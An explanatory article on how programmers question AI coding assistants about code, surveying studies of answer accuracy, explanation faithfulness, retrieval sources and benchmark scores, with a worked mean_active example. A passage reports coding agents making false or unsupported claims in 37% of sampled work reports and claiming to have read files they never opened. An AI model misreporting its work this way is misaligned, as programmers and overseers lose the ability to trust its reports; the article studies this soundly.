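# Questioning an AI coding assistant about code: what its answers and comments reveal, and where they mislead

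## What a question to a coding assistant can be about

A coding assistant is a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, that programmers use through a chat window, a code editor or a command line. Programmers have it write code, but they also ask it what an unfamiliar program does, what a comment should say, or why it wrote a line the way it did. Programmers needed such answers before coding assistants existed. A codebase, the collection of files that make up a program, can contain thousands of files and remain in use after the people who wrote it have left, and anyone who wants to change it must first find out how it works.

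When GitHub Copilot came out in 2021, it only completed the code a programmer was typing, according to *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Later versions, and rivals such as the editor Cursor, added a chat that could draw on the whole project. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, defines agentic coding as work in which the AI reads files, runs commands and makes changes on its own, whereas a chat-based assistant only returns text that the programmer must apply.

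Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. To repair a program that fails its tests (small programs that check other code), the agent might run the tests, read the error message, find, read and edit the files involved, and run the tests again. To answer a question about the codebase, it may only need to gather context by searching and reading. Each recorded action, such as opening a file or running a test, is a tool call.

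The context is all the text the model can draw on when it answers, apart from what it learned in training. It includes the conversation so far, the files the agent has opened, the output of its commands and any standing instructions. If a file is not in the context, the model can only infer its contents from other material or from general knowledge of how such files tend to look. When the context fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which may omit detailed instructions from early on.

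Claude Code saves a transcript of each session, including every message, tool call and result, to a file on the programmer's machine, but a new session starts without the earlier conversation. If a programmer opens a new session and asks "why did you write it this way?", the model can read the code but does not have the conversation that led to it.

Code also contains text for people. An inline comment is a note beside or between lines of code, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. A docstring is a description at the head of a function or file. Real Python, a Python tutorial site, recommends docstrings for behaviour, inputs, outputs and usage, and comments for local decisions that are not obvious from the code. It also warns that outdated comments mislead. Comments easily become outdated because nothing breaks when somebody changes the code without updating them. A language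 model processes comments along with the rest of its context.

### What programmers ask

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents the first large collection of real sessions with coding agents. Developers who install a logging tool from Entire.io can save their sessions alongside their code, and the researchers gather the sessions that appear in public code repositories. By September 2026 they had almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and more than 700 repositories, with over 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave each prompt one of eight labels.

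| Label | What the user wants | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | An explanation, walkthrough, summary or clarification of existing code or behaviour | 18.2% |
| Git | Help with version control, the system that stores successive versions of the code | 12.6% |
| Create new code | A new feature, script or program | 12.1% |
| Debug | The diagnosis or repair of an error | 12.1% |
| Refactor, test, connect | Restructured code; tests or other checks; links between systems | 13.5% together |
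| Other | Anything that fits none of these | 31.5% |

Understanding existing code is the most common named intent, at about 42,000 prompts. Its ranking depends a little on the labels, because the researchers split writing code into creating, refactoring and connecting, which together might outnumber it. The labelling model also saw each prompt without the surrounding conversation, so a short follow-up such as "and why?" probably landed under "other". On 100 prompts for which two of the researchers had agreed a label, the model chose the same one 76 times. The two researchers, working separately on 90 prompts, had agreed on only 68. The 18.2% figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

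The sample is skewed because its users are early adopters working in public and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. If a user abandons the agent's output entirely, the log never reaches the dataset. Sessions in which someone only asks questions and reads the answers may also be missing, which would make the figure for understanding too low.

The share was lower in a second dataset, for which Tang and colleagues labelled 74,998 messages to Cursor and GitHub Copilot, allowing several labels per message. Questions about the project at hand made up 8.19% of messages. Inquiries of any kind, which also included requests for planning advice and general technical questions, made up 19.17%. Requests to write or change code (34.53%) and reports of something broken (24.00%) were both more common than inquiries. The 8.19% is hard to compare with SWE-chat's 18.2% because the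 tools and categories differ. In the questions Tang and colleagues recorded, users mostly asked about behaviour ("How does the system determine the icon's latitude and longitude?") or checked their understanding of what a setting would do. They seldom asked about a particular piece of code, such as what calls a given function.

Neither set of labels separates questions about the code from questions about the assistant. Baumann and colleagues give "Why did you use a list here?" as an example of an ordinary message to an agent, and it would fit under "understand" just as well as a question about what the code does. But settling it would take quite different evidence, as even a very small program can show.

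### The example of mean_active

A function is a named piece of a program that takes some input and returns a result. The Python function below takes a list of users, each with a score.

```python
def mean_active(users):
    total = 0
    for user in users:
        if user.suspended:
            continue  # skip suspended users
        total += user.score
    return total / len(users)
```

The function starts a total at zero, then goes through the users, skipping suspended ones and adding each remaining user's score to the total. The words after the # sign are an inline comment. The last line divides the total by `len(users)`, the number of users on the list, including suspended ones.

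Suppose four users have scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the last is suspended. The total is 10 + 20 + 30 = 60, and the function returns 60 / 4 = 15. The mean over the active users is 60 / 3 = 20.

Suppose a programmer asks what the function does and the assistant answers, "it averages active users' scores". This is false, but a hurried reader could miss the error because the function's name, its comment and the shape of its loop all agree with the answer. The comment is true of the line beside it, since the loop does skip suspended users when it adds up the scores, but it is misleading about the function as a whole. A correct answer would be that the function adds up the scores of the users who are not suspended and divides by the number of all users. Running it on the four users above shows the difference.

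*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Ferdowsi and colleagues in which a participant relied on a comment in AI-generated code although the code did not do what the comment described.

### The program, the model's reading and the cause of an output

"What does this return for these four users?" is a question about the program. Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on how any model interprets the code, and running the program can check it. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammad, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) contains 15 questions of this kind, derived from programmers' comments on proposed changes to open-source projects. They concern how a project's own code behaves, how a library (ready-made code the project uses) behaves inside it, what values variables take, and performance. For each question, the researchers built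 small runnable examples and test cases that demonstrate the right answer.

One question is whether it matters which of two C++ operations a programmer uses to look up an entry in a table. In general it does, because the two handle a missing entry differently. But in this code an entry is never missing, and C++ forbids one of the operations there anyway, so the textbook answer doesn't apply. Evidence of this quality is available but takes a lot of work to produce, since a scoring guide for a single question took 12 person-hours on average.

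A run covers only the inputs that somebody tried, so a claim about every possible input needs an argument from the code itself. A run also can't show that 15 is the *wrong* result for `mean_active`, because that depends on what the function's owners wanted. The name is a strong hint, but proof would require checking a specification or asking the owners.

The question "What do you take this function to be for?" is about the model's reading of the program. If the assistant replies that it takes `mean_active` to average over active users, the reply is false as a description of the program but may be true as a report of how the model reads it. This matters because a model with that reading is likely to build further code on it. Evidence for the reading has to come from what the model does with the code, not from running the function. For example, the model might predict 20 for the four users,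 write a test that expects 20, or leave the last line alone when asked to correct any mistakes.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a general test of this kind. An observer sees the model's answer to one question and tries to predict its answer to a slightly altered one, sometimes with the model's explanation and sometimes without it. If the explanation is a good guide to the model, the observer should predict better with it. A single reply is weak evidence in any case, because models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. For that reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, argues against treating the output of one run as definitive.

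"Why did you write it so?" is a question about the cause of an output. An assistant that wrote `mean_active` itself might explain that it divided by `len(users)` to keep the code simple. That could be right, but the line could also have come from a similar function in a file the agent had opened, an instruction in the prompt, a pattern common in the training data, or a mixture too complex to describe in a short sentence. The transcript helps narrow down the possible causes because it shows much of what the model had in its context when it wrote the line, but it doesn't show which parts made a difference. To test a suspected cause, one can remove it and have the model write the function again several times. If the similar function was responsible, the division by `len(users)` should become rarer without it.

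Researchers who can inspect a model's internal workings have more methods, but this remains the hardest kind of question to settle. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers judge explanations by proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different things. *From Plausible to Actionable* adds that asking for an explanation may itself influence the decision, and concludes that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit models' explanations of themselves. The prediction test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* usefully measures whether an explanation carries information about what the model will do. But an explanation could pass that test without identifying the cause, just as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it.

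Whatever the question, a check on the assistant's explanation must at least be able to refute it and must rest on something the explanation cannot shape, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). Running `mean_active` meets this condition, but asking the assistant "are you sure?" does not, because the second answer comes from the same model with the first answer in its context.

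### Accurate, plausible, faithful, supported by the record

An answer is accurate if it is true of the program and plausible if it convinces a reader. The answer "it averages active users' scores" is plausible but not accurate. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a plausible explanation as one that seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct or reflects the model's reasoning.

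*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness, which it defines as how accurately the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

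Faithfulness is easy to confuse with accuracy. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu's warning that a correct argument for an answer need not describe how the model arrived at it. Suppose the assistant says that `mean_active` returns 15 for the four users because it divides by the number of all users. This is accurate, but if the model copied the 15 from a test file in its context, the explanation is unfaithful. Conversely, "I went by the name and the comment" may be a faithful explanation of a false answer.

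Claims about what an agent did concern events in a session, so they need a different standard. The record supports "I ran the tests and they passed" if the transcript shows that the tests ran and passed. Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in 37% of the 435 work reports they sampled from SWE-chat. They call such claims "unfaithful", a different use of the word from Jacovi and Goldberg's, and caution that a gap in the record does not by itself make a claim false. The code can still be wrong when the record supports the agent's claim. If no test included a suspended user, an agent can truthfully report that `mean_active` passed all its tests, and the function will still return 15 for the four users.

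## Giving the assistant the code it needs to answer

An assistant can answer a question about `mean_active` from the name alone, even when the function isn't in its context. To judge an answer, a programmer needs to know whether it came from the model's training, code pasted into the conversation, passages that a search tool fetched from an index, files that an agent found and opened itself, or a mix of these.

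### Four sources for an answer

In training, a model adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to fit a huge amount of text, including a lot of public code. It can later reproduce some of that text. Asked about Django, a popular Python framework for building websites, a model can often describe the real code without opening a file. But the weights don't update when the code changes. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) adds that models recall specific facts less reliably than they read them from the context, and that they are more likely to make things up when answering from memory. A company's private code was probably never in the training data. When a model answers without opening a file, the transcript shows only the question and the answer, so a reader can't tell from it whether the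 model recalled the answer or made it up from the names.

Pasting `mean_active` into the conversation gives the model the division by `len(users)`, but not the code the programmer left out. Suppose the only code that calls `mean_active` removes suspended users from the list first. The total and the count then cover the same people, so the function returns the right mean in practice, but nobody could tell that from the pasted lines. The programmer can easily check what code the model was given, because the pasted text stays in the conversation, although it doesn't update when the file changes. Pasting everything doesn't solve the problem of missing code, because a large codebase doesn't fit into the context and accuracy tends to fall as unrelated material accumulates there, an effect programmers call context rot.

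A search index selects the material automatically. Tools such as Cursor cut the codebase into passages and convert each one into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. They convert the question in the same way and put the closest passages into the context. A question about average scores would probably fetch `mean_active`, but it could miss the calling code that filters the list if that code uses words like "accounts" and "reports". A cut can also fall in the middle of a function, so the assistant may get the loop without its last line. The index reflects the code as it was when the index was last updated, and Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues warn that an answer from a stale index is wrong in a way that is difficult to notice. A full transcript shows the search as a tool call with its query and results, but not necessarily the age of the index.

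A coding agent can instead look through the files directly. It lists folders, searches for an exact piece of text with a command such as grep, opens the files that match, and searches for other names it finds there. A search for `mean_active` finds the code that calls the function by name, including the code that filters the list. Because the agent reads the files from disk as it searches, it sees the current code. But it can miss code that calls the function under another name, or stop searching too early.

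The searches and opened files leave the user a detailed trace of tool calls. But the raw output fills the context, so in some tools the main agent hands the search to a sub-agent, which works in its own context and returns only a condensed result. The main conversation may then show little more than the request and that result. In experiments by Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues, agents of this design made 68.8% of their tool calls inside a sub-agent.

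### How far memory goes without the code

*Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference it makes to have the code. It tested four models on the same questions about ten well-known Python projects, including Django and the testing tool pytest, under three conditions: no access to the repository; access to the code without its comments, docstrings and documentation files; and access to everything. When a repository was available, each model worked as an agent that could list folders, search the code and open files for up to 60 turns.

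The researchers produced the answers before the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 received a passage of documentation as a topic, explored the code and wrote a reference answer that had to include facts found only in the code. A model then checked the answer against the documentation, and in a further check, any claim that the code alone could not support was cut or rewritten. Finally, Claude wrote a short question to fit the answer. One question was how pytest handles clean-up steps that fail after a test. According to the reference answer, it runs all the steps anyway, starting with the most recently added, and groups the errors together.

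This procedure yielded 528 questions. Another 100 had reference answers drawn only from the documentation, so a full answer should require the documentation. GPT-5.4, acting as an LLM judge, graded each answer out of five on each of accuracy, completeness and specificity (naming particular files, functions or classes). The score is the sum divided by 15.

| Model | 528 code questions: no repository | Code only | Everything | 100 documentation questions: no repository | Code only | Everything |
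|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.891 | 0.918 | 0.682 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.442 | 0.892 | 0.899 | 0.557 | 0.867 | 0.928 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.514 | 0.873 | 0.882 | 0.639 | 0.859 | 0.950 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.482 | 0.772 | 0.755 | 0.636 | 0.840 | 0.893 |
| Mean | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |

Access to the code raised the mean score by 0.357 on the 528 questions and by 0.231 on the 100. The paper's abstract gives only the smaller gain. Comments and documentation added another 0.071 on the 100 questions and almost nothing on the 528. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the near-zero gain is partly due to their removing the claims that depended on documentation. Still, the models inferred a good deal from code without comments or documentation, at least in projects with informative names. Gemini-3.1-Pro did slightly worse with documentation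 on the 528, perhaps because it used turns reading pages that did not help.

The score of 0.500 without any code is an average of partial marks, not the share of questions the models got right. Without the repository, 87–97% of answers, depending on the model, scored below 0.70. Some of the marks reflect real knowledge, since these projects are famous and the models were probably trained on their code and documentation. The marking scheme also contributes, because it awards points for specificity to answers that name files and functions, and a model can produce plausible names without access to the code.

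Zhang and colleagues break down the marks only for the 100 documentation questions. On these, DeepSeek-V4-Pro without the repository averaged 3.54 for specificity, 2.43 for accuracy and 2.38 for completeness, which gives an overall score of (2.43 + 2.38 + 3.54) / 15 = 0.557. If specificity did not count, the mean over the four models would drop from 0.629 to about 0.57. So counting specificity explains a little of the score, but most of it comes from answers that are partly right. A programmer can't tell from the wording which part is right.

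The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. Zhang and colleagues used a single LLM judge without comparing its marks with human ones, and nobody checked the questions or reference answers by hand. The automatic check flagged minor discrepancies in 61.6% of the reference answers but kept those answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the reference answers and was also one of the four models tested, which may have helped its score. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not write any of them, scored practically the same on the 528 with code only. These weaknesses are unlikely to account for all of the benefit of having the code, which was at least 0.29 for every model on the 528.

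Models are best placed to answer from memory when a project is famous. For *SWE-QA-Pro*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose 26 less popular Python repositories. They had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer candidate questions without the code, and discarded those that the three models tended to answer well. On the 260 questions in the final set, GPT-4.1, which had not been used in the filtering, scored 3.42 out of 10 for correctness without the code and 6.86 as an agent with access to it. Its answers were about equally clear in both cases, scoring 9.23 without the code and 9.13 with it.

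However, access alone isn't enough. Llama-3.3-70B used the tools poorly, and its correctness score rose only from 2.34 to 2.84. Lyu and colleagues also removed the questions that models could answer from memory, so their results don't show how often memory is good enough for ordinary questions.

*Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) looked for memorised answers by comparing models' scores on older and newer questions. A model cannot have memorised an answer posted after its cutoff, the date its training data ends. The paper's dataset, StackRepoQA, links 1,318 questions from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, to 134 Java projects, and two models from 2024 were tested on 482 of the questions. Without access to the code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 6.59 out of 10 on questions from before its cutoff and 5.44 on later ones, while GPT-4o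 averaged 6.97 and 5.97.

Some responses repeated the accepted Stack Overflow answer almost word for word, including distinctive technical phrases. Newer questions may also have been harder or about newer software, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

Models have also memorised some repairs. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested this on *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of real bug reports that researchers use to test coding agents. Models received a task's identifier and a growing portion of the bug report, but no files. Each model showed clear signs of having been trained on the material for more than 65% of the tasks, and for more than 18% it could recall concrete content from the actual repair or its tests. A model might guess a file name from a bug report, but it could hardly guess the modified lines. A memorised answer can mislead a programmer if it is correct for a different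 version of the code.

### Finding the right code

An assistant with access to a codebase still has to find the relevant part. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues compared an agent that searched an index with one that delegated the search to a sub-agent. Four models used each design to answer 720 questions about 15 Python repositories. The agent with the index gave acceptable answers to 65.2% of the questions, against 46.2% for the agent with the sub-agent, and each acceptable answer cost less than half as much. An LLM judged the answers, and it agreed with the majority verdict of three software engineers on 84% of a sample of 800.

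The difference was 49.6 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash but between 5.6 and 10.6 for the other three models. The experiment also favored the index, because the repositories never changed and so the index could not go stale. The study did not include an agent that searches the files without a sub-agent, so it does not show that an index beats direct search in general.

The hand-off between the two agents caused 41.8% of the failures in the design with a sub-agent, and in 91% of those cases the user still received a fluent, confident answer. The agent with the index failed mostly because it never found the right code (53.6% of its failures), even after a dozen or so tool calls. In 18.1% of its failures it answered after reading little or nothing, and in 17.1% it opened the right file but misread it. In 14.9% of its failures, it wrongly told the user that the code did not exist.

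Text similarity also ignores how a program's functions call other functions and its classes build on other classes. Alebachew and colleagues stored these links in a graph, a database of items and the connections between them. For `mean_active`, such a graph would link the function directly to the calling code that filters the list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told to ignore what it had learned in training, averaged 6.12 when it could query the graph, 5.66 when it could only retrieve files by similarity, and 6.11 with both. All three scores were lower than the model's score from memory without any code, which is further evidence that memorised answers had inflated that score.

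### Guides written in advance

A codebase guide is a set of pages that a language model writes about a codebase before anyone asks a question. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has a tool called DeepWiki that generates such guides. According to Devin's documentation, they include summaries, architecture diagrams and links to the source code. Cognition's question-answering tool, Ask Devin, uses both the guide and code search. In large repositories, DeepWiki may leave out whole folders. A team can then list the pages it wants, up to 30 (or 80 for enterprise customers), and DeepWiki generates only those.

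A guide describes the code as it was when the model wrote the guide. Google's Code Wiki regenerates its guide after each change to the code, according to *Introducing Code Wiki* (Hurley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025). Its chat uses the guide as its knowledge base, so an error in the guide could carry over into the chat's answers. cubic, which makes a similar product, lets users schedule updates and suggests doing so weekly for active projects and monthly for stable ones. With a weekly schedule, an answer may describe the code as it was several days earlier.

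The version matters as well as the date. Programmers often keep several versions of a codebase, called branches, and Devin's *Index a Repository* advises users to index the ones their team is actively developing. Factory's *web viewer* lists each guide with its branch and the date it was last refreshed, so users can easily check both.

An up-to-date guide can still be wrong. In *DeepWiki and the loss of control*, the maintainer of Codebook, a spell checker for code, reports that DeepWiki recommended installing it through an extension for the editor VS Code. The repository contained code for such an extension, but it was unfinished, did not work, and had never been published. Regenerating the guide would not have helped, because the code was still in the repository and the guide omitted that nobody was supposed to use it yet. *Important Consideration*, a warning on the forum of the router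 software OpenWrt, lists other reported errors, such as wrong descriptions of settings and misleading descriptions of dependencies.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development*, tested how useful such guides are to a model. They gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passages from different kinds of documentation and asked whether a codebase had a certain feature. With passages from DeepWiki, the models reached a balanced accuracy of only 52–56%, compared with 50% for guessing. With passages from RepoAgent, a research system that describes each piece of code together with its dependencies, they reached 62–70%.

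DeepWiki was more helpful for finding the files behind a feature. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and wrong files, the models scored 29–32 with no documentation, 41–57 with DeepWiki, and 61–68 with documentation and comments by the projects' own developers. The models received only short extracts, so a reader with the whole guide might do better. Still, on this evidence, a guide is reasonably useful for finding where to look in the code, but it is a poor basis for concluding that a feature exists.

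### Choosing a source and checking which one was used

An answer from memory may be good enough for a general question about a popular library if the version doesn't matter. For questions about private code, recent changes or exact behaviour, the assistant needs the current files. A programmer could ask it to read `mean_active` and everything that calls it before answering, and to give a file and line for each claim. If the question concerns the reasons for a design or its known limitations, the assistant should have the documentation too, since those were the questions on which it made a difference in the study by Zhang and colleagues. If the assistant says that something does not exist, it is worth asking for an exact text search before believing it.

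An assistant told to read the files may not do so. Its tool calls are better evidence of what it read than its own account, because agents sometimes claim to have read files they never opened.

| Tool calls before the answer | Likely source | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Training memory, or text already in the conversation | Whether the relevant code appears earlier in the conversation |
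| A search that returns passages | An index | Whether the passages contain the whole function, and when the index was last updated |
| Text searches and opened files | The agent's own search | Whether the agent opened the lines that the answer is about |
| A task for a sub-agent | The sub-agent's condensed result | The sub-agent's own tool calls, if the product shows them |
| A request to a wiki | A codebase guide | The guide's date and branch, and the code it links to |

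The number of tool calls is a poor guide to the quality of an answer. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues found that longer searches did not tend to produce better answers, probably in part because harder questions need more searching. An opened file also doesn't prove that the answer came from it. The tool calls are most useful for ruling a source out. If an agent opened only the first six lines of `mean_active`, and the last line, which divides by `len(users)`, appears nowhere else in its context, then anything it says about the average is a guess.

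## Asking what the code does

An assistant can misdescribe what code does even when it has all the relevant files in its context. How often this happens depends partly on the kind of question.

### Kinds of question

In *SWE-QA*, Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025) classified questions that programmers had asked publicly. They collected 77,100 issues (posts that report a problem or propose a change) from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. From the 41,955 longer posts, a language model extracted 127,415 questions about understanding the code. Two annotators developed the categories from a sample of 1,000 questions, and GPT-5 sorted the rest into them.

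| Type | Share | What the programmer wants to know | Example for `mean_active` |
|---|---|---|---|
| How | 35.2% | How a system, algorithm or interface works | How does it treat suspended users? |
| Where | 28.4% | Where a feature or name is, or where data flows | Where does the project call it? |
| Why | 23.1% | The purpose of some code, or the reason for a design | Why does it skip suspended users itself? |
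| What | 13.3% | A definition, a structure or a dependency | What does it return? |

The "why" questions here are about decisions by a project's programmers, not about an assistant's own output.

A question's opening word is a rough guide to its type, since "what does it return?" and "how does it work out the average?" require reading the same lines. Mohammad and colleagues instead sort the 15 questions in RubberDuckBench by subject. Five are about libraries, four about a project's own code, four about the values of variables and two about performance.

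### Right about the language, wrong about the program

One of the library questions is the earlier C++ example from a scientific program called Mantid. It concerns two ways to look up an entry in a `std::map`, a table that pairs keys with values. If a key is missing, `at` raises an error, while square brackets silently add a new entry for it.

Here no key is ever missing, and C++ forbids square brackets because the lookup sits in a const method, a function that promises not to change the object it belongs to. The rubric, or scoring guide, awards seven points:

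| What the answer should cover | Points | Deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the two operations differ | 2 | 1 for not saying; 2 for saying they don't |
| Missing keys | 3 | 1 for not saying that the operations treat them differently; 1 for not saying that no key is ever missing here; 2 for suggesting that one could be |
| The const method | 2 | 1 for not mentioning that the method is const; 1 for not explaining that this rules out square brackets |

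Suppose an assistant answers that the two differ because `at` raises an error for a missing key and square brackets insert a default value, so `at` is safer here in case the key is absent. A C++ textbook could contain much the same answer. It gets both points for the difference, but loses all three for missing keys because it treats an impossible case as a real concern, and the last two because it never mentions the const method. Its score is 2 out of 7, or 29%. To earn the other five points, the assistant would have to consider the code around the lookup.

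Mohammad and colleagues asked 20 models, mostly from 2025, each of the 15 questions three times. They describe prompting the models directly and mention no tools for exploring the project. Three of the researchers marked every answer by hand. The average score was 60.2%. Grok 4 scored highest at 69.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4 (68.5%) and GPT-5 (67.8%). Grok 4's lead over the next 12 models was not statistically significant.

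Most of these points were partial credit. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 each got full marks in all three trials on two of the 15 questions, and no other model did so on more than one. The best result was three questions even when full marks in a single trial were enough.

The models averaged 63.7% on questions about libraries and 55.0% on questions about a project's own code. Averages calculated from the paper's other figures are roughly 62% for questions about the values of variables and 58% for questions about performance. Libraries would plausibly be easier, since a model has probably seen many programs that use a popular library. But the comparison uses only five library questions and four about a project's own code, so one unusual question could change it a lot. The mix of programming languages doesn't explain the gap, because models did worst on Python, which was used in three of the five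 library questions but only one of the four about a project's own code.

### Omissions and false statements

The rubrics in RubberDuckBench deduct more points for false statements than for omissions. In the `std::map` question, an answer loses one point for omitting that the key is always present and two for suggesting that it might be missing.

The same distinction applies to `mean_active`. If the assistant says "It adds up the scores of users who aren't suspended and divides the total", it leaves out what the function divides by, but a careful reader can notice the gap and ask. If it says "It divides the total by the number of active users", the answer is false, because the function counts suspended users too, and nothing in the wording prompts the reader to check.

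On average, the models made false statements on 58.3% of the questions. Grok 4 did so on six of the 15, the fewest of any model. OpenAI's o3 did so on ten, although it had the fifth-highest score overall. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 made false statements on seven questions each, fewer than most, but scored lower overall because they left more out. A single score can therefore hide whether an assistant tends to leave things out or make things up.

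### Which types of question go wrong most

For the test in *SWE-QA*, language models wrote new questions about 15 Python projects, using templates for each category. The models were instructed to make the questions as difficult as possible and to avoid any that a simple lookup could answer. A model also drafted reference answers, and people then screened the questions and corrected the answers. The final test has 720 questions, divided equally among the four types. On average, an answer draws on about nine functions in three files, so these questions are probably harder than most that programmers ask.

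Peng and colleagues tested six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an LLM judge, gave each answer up to 20 points for each of correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning. When the models worked as agents in OpenHands, an open-source system for running coding agents, their average scores out of 100 were:

| Type | Average | Highest-scoring kind | Lowest-scoring kind |
|---|---|---|---|
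| Why | 69.8 | Reasons for a design (71.5) | Performance (67.2) |
| How | 69.1 | Steps of an algorithm (69.8) | Design of a whole system (68.6) |
| Where | 66.8 | Location of a name (68.7) | Flow of data and control (65.1) |
| What | 65.8 | Definitions (68.9) | Architecture (61.8) |

Peng and colleagues suggest that models do best when the answer is written out in comments or documentation, and worse when they have to assemble it from several files. The differences between question types are modest, though. The gap between the easiest project, Flask (75.4), and the hardest, Pylint (62.0), was over three times as large as the gap between "why" and "what" questions.

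The high score for "why" also needs some caution. A model drafted the reference answers from the code and documentation, and experts then corrected them. An assistant that gives a sensible reason for a design will often match such an answer, even if the programmers had another reason that they never wrote down.

### What agents gain, and how they still fail

On the same questions, GPT-5.1 scored 61.4 when given only the question, about 67 when also given passages from a search index, and 70.8 when run as an agent in OpenHands. The total scores understate the improvement because the model's answers were already clear and relevant when it hadn't seen any code. Its combined score for correctness and completeness rose from 17.0 to 23.9 out of 40, while its clarity score fell slightly.

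Other models gained more. Kimi K2 went from 51.5 to 67.7 with another agent system, SWE-agent. But Qwen3-Coder-30B, the smallest of the six, scored 57.4 with SWE-agent and 64.9 with an index, so a weaker model may do better with passages picked out by a search tool. Agents also read far more. In OpenHands, the models read an average of about 87,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per question, compared with 94 when given only the question.

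An agent that starts in the wrong file may never leave it. *DEEPREPOQA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this with a system that keeps several lines of search open. After each step, a model scores how useful the result was. The system then continues from the most promising point, even if it left that point earlier, with some preference for points it has tried less often. With GPT-5.1, the system scored 70.1 on the SWE-QA questions, compared with 64.2 for OpenHands. The commercial editor Cursor, with no limit on its steps, scored 70.7. "What" and "where" questions again scored lowest.

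One question was what `StandardScaler`, a tool in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, does to target variables. A target is the value a model learns to predict, and features are the inputs it predicts from. `StandardScaler` rescales features, but it ignores any target it is given. The OpenHands agent found only code about features, assumed that targets were treated the same way, and gave a wrong answer.

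The new system made similar mistakes. When asked where a project calls the function that parses argument specifications, it named a different function that does something similar in another file. It never searched for the literal name, `parse_args_spec`. In another case, the question's phrase "structured container" could describe either `AppInfo`, which holds data about an application, or `AppWrap`, which wraps what the application displays, so the system confused the two.

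In its best answers, the system always reached the right file within the first two steps. Its answers averaged 15.1 out of 20 for clarity and 10.5 for correctness, so clarity was a poor sign of correctness.

### Questions that need a running program

Reading code is sometimes not enough to answer a question about it. For *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), software engineers wrote 124 questions that require an agent to run the software and observe it. Each question has a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passes if an LLM judge finds that it meets every one. *RepoEviAgent* (Hu, 2026) applies the same rule to the essential items in a newer set of 334 questions covering five programming languages.

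One SWE Atlas question asks why SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding service, sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. This happens because two contacts can share a reply address, and the program uses whichever it finds first. GPT-5.4 set up the program with a database, created two contacts with the same address, sent four test replies and showed one reaching the wrong user. Its answer still failed because the checklist also required a test in which no contact matched. Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code and did not reproduce the fault.

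GPT models mostly failed by leaving out something the checklist required. Claude models' most common failure, at 46%, was explaining the code when the task called for evidence from running it. Because failed answers in SWE Atlas are often incomplete, the failure rate doesn't measure how many answers were false.

When Raghavendra and colleagues published their results in May 2026, GPT-5.4 had the best score on these questions, 40.8%. By October, Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard had Claude Opus 5 at 63.2%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 60.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 59.1%. The margins of error are about five points, so the order of these three is uncertain. The improvement over time is much clearer. Four successive versions of Claude Opus, all running in Claude Code, scored 33.3%, 40.3%, 57.3% and 63.2%. The text on the leaderboard page still gives an outdated top score of 35%.

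The scores from RubberDuckBench and *SWE-QA* are out of date as well. The leaderboard that Mohammad and colleagues keep for RubberDuckBench lists only the same 20 models. *DEEPREPOQA* appeared in August 2026, but its strongest model was GPT-5.1, from 2025. Current assistants would probably score higher on all three, though nobody has shown by how much.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Questions | What the models could use | Marking | Best result |
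|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammad and colleagues, RubberDuckBench | 15 from code reviews | A prompt | People, with partial credit | 69.3% of points; 2 of 15 fully right in every trial |
| Peng and colleagues, *SWE-QA* | 720 written by models | From the question alone up to an agent | LLM judge, with partial credit | 70.8 out of 100 |
| Scale Labs, *SWE Atlas* | 124 by engineers | An agent that runs the software | LLM judge, all or nothing | 63.2% of questions passed |

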